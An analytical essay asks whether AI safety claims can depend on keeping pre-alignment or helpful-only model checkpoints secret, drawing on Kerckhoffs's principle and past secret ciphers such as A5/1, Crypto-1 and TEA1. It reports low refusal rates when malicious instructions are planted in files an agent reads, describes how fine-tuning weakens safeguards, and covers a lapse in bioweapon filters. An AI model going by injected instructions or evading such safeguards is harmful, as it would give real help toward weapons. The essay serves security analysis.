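# Should AI safety ever depend on keeping intermediate checkpoints secret?

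## Checkpoints, safety training and what it means to rely on a secret

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the version the developer deploys or releases. Many intermediate checkpoints were saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so they will often comply with requests that the finished model would refuse. Some safety claims therefore hold only as long as outsiders don't have these checkpoints.

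### From raw text to a model that refuses

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model adjusts its weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this process for six models of different sizes. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and general command of language, and uses most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is the base model, which predicts text and has had no safety training. Given a question, it may answer or may simply write more questions.

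Instruction training comes next. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training the existing weights further on a smaller dataset, here made up of example requests and good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. A scoring system grades the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Safety training uses much the same methods. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company taught its two gpt-oss models at this stage to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. The result is the aligned model.

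The stages overlap more than this outline suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes mixing instruction data into a middle stage that still counts as part of building the base model. The K2 Team did the same. A late checkpoint from such a run may follow instructions fairly well before anyone has trained it to refuse anything. Pretraining and the middle stages took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, and everything afterwards, including training in step-by-step reasoning, took about nine. Safety training comes late and takes fairly little time, and the model already knows most of what it will know by then.

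### Why so many copies exist

Hardware failures interrupt training runs that last for months, so developers save checkpoints along the way. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes the computing cluster of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives five minutes as the typical interval between saves. Training can also go wrong when the hardware works. During pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model, the prediction error would suddenly jump, and the team had to resume the run from a checkpoint. The team saved one every 250 steps, or about 1,800 over the whole of pretraining. It had to go back further than the latest checkpoint forty times, once by more than 4,000 steps.

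Checkpoints are used for much more than crash recovery. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to re-divide a saved checkpoint to fit a different set of machines. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to hand a model from one stage to the next, and 19,844 times to run evaluations. The count excludes jobs that needed no re-division and includes image and video models, so it is not an exact measure of how language-model checkpoints are used. Still, it suggests that checkpoints routinely move between storage systems, training jobs and test machines, which any proposal to keep them secret has to take into account.

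Labs also deliberately make helpful-only checkpoints, which follow instructions and have no training to refuse harmful ones. Labs use them mainly to measure danger, because a model that declines to answer a virology question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals tended to lower scores on several of its biological tests, so some of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, which still occasionally refused.

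OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b by training the finished model further. Such a model is made after safety training, but leaking it would have the same effect as leaking one saved before safety training. The term "pre-alignment weights" covers both base models and helpful-only models.

### What safety training changes

Safety training changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves most of the knowledge alone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers a way to put numbers on this. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and estimates it as a product:

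effective dangerous capability ≈ compliance rate × accuracy on a proxy test of hazardous knowledge

The "safety gap" is the difference between this quantity for the finished model and for the same model without its safeguards. In an invented example, a model gets 70% of the proxy questions right but complies with only 2% of harmful requests, which gives 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. Without refusals, it complies with 95% at the same accuracy, which gives 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The gap is therefore 0.651. For a model with 30% accuracy and the same compliance rates, it would be only 0.279. So if refusals are the main safeguard, losing them becomes more dangerous as models learn more. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that a model knows as much about the questions it refuses as about those it answers, and because proxy questions are very different from a real attack.

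Models also refuse less consistently than headline scores suggest. The largest K2-Horizon model averaged 0.976 out of 1 on chat tests of refusing plainly harmful requests. When the same model worked as an agent with access to tools and files, it fully refused 46.9% of 254 malicious tasks. The rate was 2.5% when the malicious instruction was in a web page or file that the agent came across. The K2 Team attributes this to the model recognising alarming words better than harmful actions. The tests did not cover biological or chemical weapons, but the results are consistent with the general picture that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of request without removing the underlying ability.

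Filtering the pretraining data is different because it targets the knowledge itself. OpenAI did some of this filtering for gpt-oss, particularly of hazardous biosecurity material.

### Who holds which checkpoint

Three situations cover most of the cases that matter here. In the first, the model is closed and every checkpoint is private. People use it only through the servers of the developer or its partners, as with Claude Fable 5.1. This lets the developer put safeguards outside the model as well as in it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic relaxes some of the outside safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those outside safeguards.

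In the second situation, the developer publishes the aligned model and withholds the base model. Ettinger and colleagues mention a well-known example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, but Alibaba has never released its base model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and that fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Withholding the base model therefore keeps less secret, because outsiders already have a closely related model. Experiments would have to show whether they could recover the base model from it.

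In the third case, every checkpoint is public, or nearly so. The Olmo 3 release includes all the intermediate checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage of a model trained on AMD chips. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints across its six models. The 68 from its largest model are only some of those saved, but they span every stage of training, which is enough for safety purposes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that requires downloaders to accept a usage policy. This requirement gives the developers a channel for sending out updates, but it keeps nothing secret. No safety claim about models like these can depend on a hidden checkpoint, because no checkpoint worth hiding remains unpublished.

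### The publication test

A safety claim depends on a secret if it would fail once the secret were public. One way to test this is to ask whether the claim would still hold if the developer published the checkpoint tomorrow. The test is closely related to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The quality of a developer's security affects how likely a leak is, and therefore how much anyone should worry, but not whether the claim depends on secrecy.

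The wording of a safety claim can determine whether publishing a checkpoint could make it false. "Our service refuses requests for help with weapons" remains true whichever checkpoint is published, since the service will go on refusing. But the claim people outside the company care about, "The public cannot get this model's help with weapons," may become false.

Pathogens are a fair example for the second claim, because every frontier lab's safety framework refers to biological risk, according to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The developer of a closed model might say that the public cannot get the model's help in making a pathogen, and give three reasons: the model refuses, filters on the servers block what gets past the refusals, and no helpful-only version has leaked. Real arguments are similar but have more parts. For known biological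 and chemical weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen exchanges as they happen, controls on who may bypass them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. The company's February 2026 risk report likewise included weight security alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls.

These supports normally back one another up, so one can fail without disaster. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same fault switched off logging, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It could still repair the fault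 because the weights had stayed on its servers.

Publication of a helpful-only checkpoint would be different. The published model does not refuse harmful requests, and outsiders can run it on their own machines without the developer's filters. Refusals and filters are lost as soon as secrecy is, so secrecy was always the developer's only protection in this case.

How badly the claim then fares depends on what the model can do without its refusals. At one end there is no dependence on secrecy at all. The developer has tested the model in its most dangerous form and found that it gives no serious help, so publication changes nothing. OpenAI argued along these lines for gpt-oss-120b. It trained versions of the model for harmful biology and for hacking, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might, and its safety advisory group concluded that even these fell short of the company's "High" capability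 threshold. An argument like this is only as good as the imitation attacker, but it needs no secret. (OpenAI kept those versions private all the same.)

Secrecy can also be one layer of protection that delays misuse. Suppose the model without refusals gives an attacker real but partial help. The attacker still has to get past obstacles outside the model, such as the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders, and other developers' open-weight models will probably offer similar help before long. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Hiding a checkpoint loses most of its protective value once somebody else publishes an equally capable one, so the developer can honestly claim only that the public cannot get this help yet. If the checkpoint were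 published tomorrow, the public would get the help sooner, but the outside obstacles would remain.

In the most extreme case, the safety claim depends entirely on keeping the checkpoint secret. The model without refusals would give a novice decisive help, and nothing outside the model would hinder them. The claim then fails as soon as the checkpoint becomes public, and nothing done afterward can restore it.

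Claims in the same safety document can depend on secrecy to different degrees. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. This claim is about the model's ability, and part of the evidence comes from experts working with a helpful-only version, so it would mostly hold if the weights were published, unless outsiders trained the model further. The safety claim about known weapons depends more on secrecy. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and says that its protections keep the catastrophic risk low but not negligible. Nearly all of those protections apply to Anthropic's own service and its users, so if the weights were no longer secret, an attacker would face mainly the obstacles that exist outside the company.

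### Secrets other than weights

Developers also keep their methods, data and test questions secret, but they can disclose these separately from checkpoints. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, scores a description of the training stages, a description of their objectives and the release of training code as separate items. A company could publish all three and keep every checkpoint private. Conversely, many open-weight releases come without the training data or the full code.

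A leaked recipe is worth much less to most people than a leaked checkpoint. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and a rival with the full recipe and the data would still have to pay for a similar amount of computing. The finished checkpoint takes up about 61 gibibytes and runs on one high-end chip. Keeping the weights secret therefore holds back everyone, not just the organisations that already own a data centre and could use a leaked recipe.

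Evaluators keep test questions secret because a model that has seen a question in training can answer it from memory, which makes its score unreliable. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss-120b on biology questions that it and its partners had never published, and on 350 held-out virology questions from the testing organisation SecureBio. A leak would undermine the scores and any safety claim that cites them, but the developer could then commission new questions. Making a new checkpoint would not fix a checkpoint leak, because the old one would still work as well as before.

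## Which secrets security can rest on

Every secure system keeps something secret, even if it is only a password. Kerckhoffs's principle is an old rule in cryptography about which secrets a system can safely depend on. Kerckhoffs had telegrams in mind when he wrote it, so applying it to checkpoints takes some care.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article with six requirements for a military cipher. The second, translated literally, is that the system must not demand secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without inconvenience. The "system" means the encryption method and any equipment, but not the key, which the sender and receiver agree on and can change. In a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the shifting is the method and the number of places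 is the key. This cipher fails Kerckhoffs's requirement badly, because an enemy who knows the method has only 25 keys to try.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which compares openness in computer security and in AI, traces the idea from Kerckhoffs to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon turned it into an assumption for designers: "The enemy knows the system being used." In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under the name "open design". They wrote that protection should depend on "the possession of specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords" rather than on attackers' ignorance. Shostack reprints the passage in *Friday Star Wars*.

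The first argument for the principle is that many people have to know a design. An army must teach its cipher to every signals clerk, and a software company ships its program to every customer. Sooner or later an enemy captures a machine, bribes a clerk or takes the program apart. The army then has to retrain everyone and reissue the equipment, whereas to replace a key it only has to agree on a new one. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* adds that hiding a method from a determined enemy may be impossible in the long run. *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, calls systems that rely on a secret method "brittle", a word it takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, because little protection remains once the method is out. Worse, an attacker who discovers the method and keeps quiet can exploit it for a long time before anyone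 thinks of replacing it.

Hidden designs also tend to go unexamined. According to *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Kerckhoffs blamed the poor ciphers of his day on ignorance of past attacks, and he wanted officers to learn codebreaking so they would stop repeating the same mistakes. If security depends on the secrecy of the key, any number of reviewers can check the method for flaws without endangering messages.

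Petitcolas, who has put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that Kerckhoffs's principle only requires designers to treat their method as public while they design it. The method itself can stay secret, so an intelligence agency can follow the principle fully and still classify its ciphers. People often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity" and wrongly take it to mean that a secure system hides nothing but its keys.

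Relying entirely on one secret is also acceptable in principle. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) noted that with RSA, a widely used public cipher, a user's private key is often the only real obstacle between an eavesdropper and the message. This goes against the usual advice to have several layers of defence, but cryptographers accept it because keys make unusually good secrets.

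### How a checkpoint compares with a key

A good key is small, random and known to very few people. Nobody can work it out from public material, and its owners can replace it after a leak. A checkpoint does poorly on most of these properties, and developers cannot replace one that has leaked.

A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so it fits on a slip of paper or inside a sealed security chip. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than four billion times as much, and running it means loading all of that into the memory of one or more large processors. But the model's size also makes it slower to steal. A thief can photograph a key in a second, while copying 140 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, which gives a developer that watches its outgoing traffic some chance of noticing.

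Randomness matters because it lets people calculate the risk. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in a comment on the CERIAS post that one can work out exactly how likely an adversary is to guess a random key, while nobody can do the same for a secret method. There are 2^256 possible 256-bit keys, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around 2 × 10^51 years on average to find the right one. (Departures from randomness help attackers: the German rules for setting the Enigma machine excluded some combinations, which left the Allies fewer to test.)

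Weights are not random in this sense, since training derives them from data by mostly well-known methods. An attacker doesn't need the same 70 billion numbers, which nobody will ever guess, because a different model with the same abilities would do. Other developers are building such models, and the developer keeping its checkpoints secret can only forecast when somebody will release one, so it can't quantify the risk as a cryptographer can.

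Two correspondents can share a key that no one else has seen. Checkpoints are moved around more, as ByteDance's figures suggested, and a helpful-only model is no use unless evaluators can run it. A developer can limit the number of people who could copy the model by letting evaluators send it prompts without giving them the file. Even then, far more staff and machines will usually handle the weights than would handle a well-kept key.

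Whether outsiders can work out a checkpoint from public material depends on what the developer has released. A random key has no relation to anything published. An RSA private key, however, is mathematically related to a published key, so RSA is secure only while nobody has a fast way to compute one from the other. Cryptographers came to trust it after it had withstood years of public attempts to break it. A withheld base model is the direct ancestor of the aligned model its developer has released, so its secrecy depends on how hard it is to recover the base model from the aligned one. Researchers have studied that problem for far less time than RSA.

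Unlike a cryptographic key, a checkpoint is not renewable, meaning that its developer cannot replace it in a way that makes a leaked copy useless. The owner of a leaked key can generate a new one in a fraction of a second. The old key will still decrypt any earlier messages that an eavesdropper has stored, but nothing encrypted after the change. A developer can train a successor to a leaked model, but the leaked copies will go on working. This difference deserves more weight than the others because good security can make up for a checkpoint's size or the number of people who handle it, which affect only the chance of a leak, but cannot make the checkpoint secret again after one.

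### A checkpoint is the content

An encrypted telegram involves a method, a key and a message. A checkpoint is most like the message, so treating it as a poor key is partly misleading. Kerckhoffs wanted an army's encryption to stay secure even if the enemy learned the method, but he never suggested that the army could publish its orders. A developer that keeps a checkpoint private is protecting content, as a hospital does with its records, and this breaks no rule of cryptography.

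The usual way to protect content is to encrypt it, which creates a key that can be replaced. A thief who takes only the encrypted checkpoint can't read it. If the developer suspects that the key has leaked but the file has not, it can encrypt the file again under a new key. But processors can compute only with decrypted weights, so a readable copy exists somewhere whenever the model is running. Changing the key doesn't help once a thief has a readable copy, or has both the encrypted file and the old key.

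Computer scientists have seen this kind of loss before. Hall, Mundahl and Park describe how AOL, Netflix and others published datasets they believed were anonymous, and how researchers then identified people in them. Organisations became more cautious, but nobody could undo the publication. The sensible response is to keep few copies of sensitive data and guard them well. Hospitals, for example, can reasonably keep confidential records even though a leak would be irreversible.

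If a developer's safety claim would fail once a helpful-only version of its model leaked, the claim depends on that version staying secret, much as a cipher depends on its key staying secret. Kerckhoffs's reasoning counts against using a checkpoint this way, but not against storing the same file privately for research. A hospital likewise keeps a patient's file private without using its secrecy as evidence that some other product is safe.

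### When disclosure helps the defender

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle when it is worth hiding something other than a key. Computer-security experts believed that secrecy was a weak defence, while military experts followed the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire, who had been chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, reconciled these views in a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He asked how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and the answers give four cases.

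| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

How well a secret protects a system depends on the kind of attack. In the 2001 draft of the model, Swire used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly if trespassers keep coming, learn from each attempt where the pit is, and tell their friends. Attacks on computers usually meet these conditions. Probing a firewall takes almost no effort, the attacker can see whether the probe worked, and a successful trick can spread around the world overnight.

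A defender can regain some of the advantage by changing the defences. If the defender fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier attacks. Swire thought keys worked for the same reason, since learning one user's key doesn't help an attacker with the next user, and changing a key makes knowledge of the old one useless. Hidden surveillance is an exception to the general weakness of secrecy, because an intruder can walk past a concealed camera many times without learning that it is there.

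While an AI model's weights stay on the developer's servers, an attacker has to send prompts through an account. The developer can watch the attempts, close the account and change the filters. An attacker with a leaked copy can experiment in private for as long as they like and share whatever works.

Swire had imagined a program that froze permanently when somebody tampered with it. In *Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that anyone who has the program can return it to an earlier state and start again, as an attacker could with a leaked model. Swire replied that attackers often can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system, as a model does on its developer's servers. A safeguard that works only because attackers don't know how it works may therefore last a while on a server, but it is risky to rely on one in weights that might leak.

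A dangerous helpful-only checkpoint falls under the table's military case, where secrecy makes sense. Publishing it would help attackers a lot, and although outside researchers would learn something from it, they could not use that knowledge to repair the copies in circulation. Once other developers publish equally capable models, the checkpoint moves towards the public-domain case.

Placing a real checkpoint is harder than this suggests. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the model but thought Swire had underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn, and warned that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate. Aitel was much harsher, complaining that Swire's paper never defined "effective" and offered nothing testable. That criticism is partly fair. The model ranks factors as high or low and doesn't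 produce a probability, so it is mainly useful for showing a developer which facts to find out.

A developer may also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article treated the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as two largely independent questions. A company might withhold a base model simply because rivals could build on it. That ordinary commercial decision becomes a safety matter only if the company then counts the secrecy as a safeguard.

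### Repair is the point of disclosure

The best-known arguments for openness in computer security are about flaws. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short working document for internet standards engineers, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding a vulnerability makes it less likely that anyone will repair it and more likely that criminals will exploit it. Hackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge of flaws spreads quickly among them, while defenders who keep quiet leave other defenders uninformed. Their example was a weakness in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Attackers knew of it long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush thought the secrecy had probably delayed a cryptographic fix. They still supported giving manufacturers a short early warning before publication.

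The document remained a draft and contains no measurements. A later empirical study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target systems, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Disclosure thus causes harm, which defenders accept because they expect the flaw to be fixed.

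If researchers publish a finding that a certain kind of safety training is easy to undo, developers can change their methods for the next model, and governments and customers can stop trusting claims that relied on the old methods. Publishing a helpful-only checkpoint doesn't fix anything, so Bellovin and Bush's argument supports being open about how safeguards work and where they fail, but gives little support to releasing dangerous weights. Outsiders may need access to the weights to test certain claims, but a developer can grant access to a few researchers without giving everyone a copy.

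### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park think that AI developers should borrow three habits from computer security, one of which is stating what a system does not guarantee. They found that work on AI has concentrated on what systems do guarantee. Security engineers write a threat model, which sets out the attacks that a system should withstand and those that it is not designed to stop. A developer that relies on a secret checkpoint could state in one line that its safety claim assumes no helpful-only version has leaked. Regulators would then know that they had to examine the company's security as well as its model, and that a theft would void the claim.

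The paper also calls for developers to invite outside scrutiny. Security researchers often faced legal threats before companies began to pay them for reporting flaws, and the terms of service of many AI products still discourage similar work. Finally, the paper argues that the public needs ways to trust technology that most people cannot judge for themselves, as certification provides for bridges. These practices don't require anyone to publish weights, and openness in security, as the paper describes it, has never meant disclosing every detail.

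They also say where the analogy is weak. A conventional system usually keeps its design separate from the private data it handles, but training mixes the data into the model, so disclosing even part of the weights may expose what was in the data. They know of no good equivalent in security for a second problem, which is that disclosure can spoil a measurement because people who know how a system is scored can aim for the score.

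Misuse is a further difficulty. Security researchers have long defended tools that criminals also use, such as encrypted messaging, because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists. Hall, Mundahl and Park see only a limited parallel with AI, and no parallel to the fear that widespread AI tools could threaten human survival. They also mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, mainly because its vulnerabilities, like AI's, are hard to fix. This seems right for checkpoints, because a software company can send its customers a patch, but nobody can patch a published pathogen sequence or weights on a stranger's hard drive.

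### Obscurity as an extra cost

Supporters of obscurity are right that it makes attackers work harder. An early populariser of the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the 1990s later argued in a CERIAS post that people had taken it too far. An attacker who doesn't know a system's layout has to probe it, which takes more effort and can make the attack easier to notice. Most software in use contains undiscovered flaws, and it is safer while they remain undiscovered. Swire heard from security experts that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers were following a script and got stuck when one step failed. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) went further and proposed making programs so hard to work out that obscurity would become a proper source of security, though this was a hope for future research rather than a working method.

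None of this justifies relying on obscurity alone. Hall, Mundahl and Park agree that hiding the design of an already strong system may make it harder to attack, but they object to obscurity as the main protection. The CERIAS post reaches the same conclusion. Schneier adds that secrecy mostly contributes to a false feeling of security, which is a particular danger for a company that has never had to find out how its model would fare without secrecy.

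With a checkpoint, the extra cost also falls almost entirely on the first thief. Suppose stealing a certain helpful-only model would cost $20 million. That would deter nearly everyone who might want to misuse it, and a developer would be foolish to give up such an obstacle. But if one group steals the model and posts it online, everyone after them needs only a download and a machine to run it on. The expense will have delayed their access, and the value of that delay depends on what others did in the meantime, such as whether gene-synthesis companies improved their screening of orders.

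## What happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret

Engineers kept building ciphers with secret designs for more than a century after Kerckhoffs advised against relying on them. Five cases are well documented. A5/1 and A5/2 encrypt calls on GSM, the second-generation mobile phone network. Crypto-1 protects MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for public transport and office doors. KeeLoq protected remote car keys and garage-door openers, and GEA-1 encrypted early mobile internet connections. TEA1 encrypts radio traffic under TETRA, a standard for police, emergency services and infrastructure.

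| Cipher | In use from | Design became public | Scale | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 and A5/2 | Early 1990s | 1994 (leaked outline of A5/1); 1999 (both, from a phone) | About 230 million customers in 2000 | Published alternative in 2002; A5/2 barred from new phones in 2007 |
| Crypto-1 | 1994 | 2007, from the chip | Arguably the most common "secure" contactless tag | No single date; each operator had to change its own cards |
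| KeeLoq | Mid-1990s | 2006, leaked document | Car keys and garage openers from several makers | No single date; owners needed new hardware |
| GEA-1 | About 2000 (designed in 1998) | 2021, researchers' paper after a leak | Phones worldwide with early mobile data | Barred from new phones in 2013; still common in 2021 |
| TEA1 | After 1995 | 2023, from a radio | Part of a system with millions of radios | Still under way in 2026 |

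### From mobile calls to car keys

GSM's designers worked in the 1980s, when governments did not want civilians to have strong cryptography, and they aimed only to match the security of a landline. Export rules restricted the A5/1 cipher, so networks outside Europe needed a weaker one, A5/2 (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008, *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*). Manufacturers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see either design. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2001) puts the number of customers at about 130 million for A5/1 and 100 million for A5/2.

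A rough outline of the GSM cipher A5/1 leaked in 1994. Five years later, Briceno recovered the full designs of A5/1 and A5/2 from an ordinary phone, and other cryptographers broke A5/2 immediately. Barkan and colleagues eventually found a way to recover an A5/2 key in under a second on a personal computer. They also showed that a medium-sized organisation could eavesdrop on communications encrypted with A5/1, at a time when GSM had more than a billion customers.

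The weaker cipher also endangered people who thought they were using a stronger one. A GSM phone uses the same key whichever cipher it runs, so an attacker who could make the phone switch to A5/2 could learn the key that protected its other calls. A5/3, whose design is public, arrived in 2002, but it could not fully protect a phone that still supported A5/2. The mobile standards body 3GPP didn't bar A5/2 from new phones until 2007, eight years after A5/2's design became public. Publishing a design doesn't make up for a short key. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, estimated that eleven high-end consumer graphics cards could break GSM encryption within a year even where the network uses A5/3.

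Plötz (2008) calls MIFARE Classic arguably the most widely deployed type of "secure" radio tag. Its maker, Philips, advertised "advanced security levels", and the card used a 48-bit key (Chaos Computer Club, 2007, slides). Plötz and Karsten Nohl presented the slides at a hacker conference in December 2007, after working out the cipher from photographs of the chip. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, notes that people had commonly thought this kind of reverse engineering too expensive to attempt.

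*Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) lists serious weaknesses in the cipher and the card's random numbers. London's Oyster cards used the technology, and the Dutch government began to reconsider its plan for a national transport card. A Dutch university team then recovered secret keys from its own building's access system. NXP, which had taken over Philips's chip business, tried to stop the team from publishing, but a judge ruled against the company in July 2008, as Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* records.

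KeeLoq relied on secret keys as well as a secret design. A confidential description of the cipher leaked in 2006, and *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008) reported a complete break, verified on several commercial products. The attack could extract both the key in an individual remote control and the manufacturer's key, which was stored in every receiver. A driver can buy a new remote control, but a manufacturer cannot change the key in receivers it has already sold, so that key was no easier to replace than a checkpoint.

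GEA-1 stayed secret for longer. Experts at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998, and Barkan and colleagues noted nine years later that the design was still not public. An anonymous source eventually gave it to a group of academics. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) showed that its 64-bit key gives only 40 bits of security. An attacker has to try about a trillion possibilities, while a sound design would require nearly 17 million times as many. The structure that causes this weakness was so unusual that they concluded it was deliberate. They found no deliberate weakness in its successor, GEA-2, but could still break it if they already knew a fair amount of the traffic.

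ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in new phones in 2013, according to Park's course presentation on the paper. Most handsets still supported it in 2021. After the academics contacted ETSI, it decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

### Police and emergency radio

TETRA's four original ciphers are for different customers. TEA2 is for emergency services in Europe and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 are for general use. TEA4 is little used, but TEA1's users include railways, pipelines and electricity grids. Only approved manufacturers could see the designs, and they had to protect the radios against anyone taking them apart.

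Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, got past that protection on an ordinary Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) reports that TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key and then compresses it to 32 bits. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys instead of 1.2 × 10^24, and one graphics card of a type sold since 2016 could try them all in under a minute. The researchers told the Dutch national cyber security centre in December 2021, then waited until the summer of 2023 to publish so that operators could install fixes.

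ETSI said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength and denied that the cipher contained a backdoor. Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that ETSI had just given the definition of a backdoor. Alich, Askeland and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, consider the word "backdoor" debatable. They point out, however, that an openly stated 32-bit key would have satisfied the same export rules, so the longer key mainly misled customers.

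Nondisclosure agreements had kept even the companies that install TETRA systems uninformed, but some outsiders knew more. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that academics in Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source, had found the same weakness, and did not intend to publish it. An intelligence service that found the weakness would have had even less reason to disclose it, so outsiders may have had any of these designs before it became public.

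Any repair to TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios. An operator who wants to stop using TEA1 has to update or replace every device, with no secure transition period, which Meijer and colleagues expected to be infeasible in many cases. Export rules also limit the choice of replacement cipher. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Zetter said to Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, that infrastructure companies cannot switch to TEA2 because it is only for emergency services. He replied that TEA3 was available to states considered able to have it.

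In July 2023, ETSI (2023) recommended adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects messages from one radio to the other. It also said it knew of no attacks on working networks. Meijer and colleagues had warned that they could not vouch for the end-to-end products, which were proprietary and very hard to obtain for study. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Midnight Blue later examined some of this technology and found flaws in it too. One option advertised a 128-bit cipher but provided 56 bits, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*. Some users who followed ETSI's advice may therefore have added a second secretly weakened cipher to the first.

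Replacement was still incomplete in April 2026, when ETSI's *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026) set out the alternatives to TEA1. ETSI advises operators to keep any changeover between the original ciphers as short as possible, because a network that runs two of them on the same base stations uses one common key for certain messages. An attacker who obtains that key by breaking TEA1 can also read those messages when the stronger cipher encrypts them. GSM phones had the same problem with A5/2. Two of the alternatives, TEA4 and the newer TEA7, have an effective key length of only 56 bits, but ETSI now discloses this.

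ETSI also gave up secrecy in November 2023, when it announced that it would publish every TETRA cipher, including the new ones it had introduced in 2022 and intended to keep secret, and invited academics to review them. It explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s. ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2024) contains the four original designs.

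### A secret can come out without doing harm

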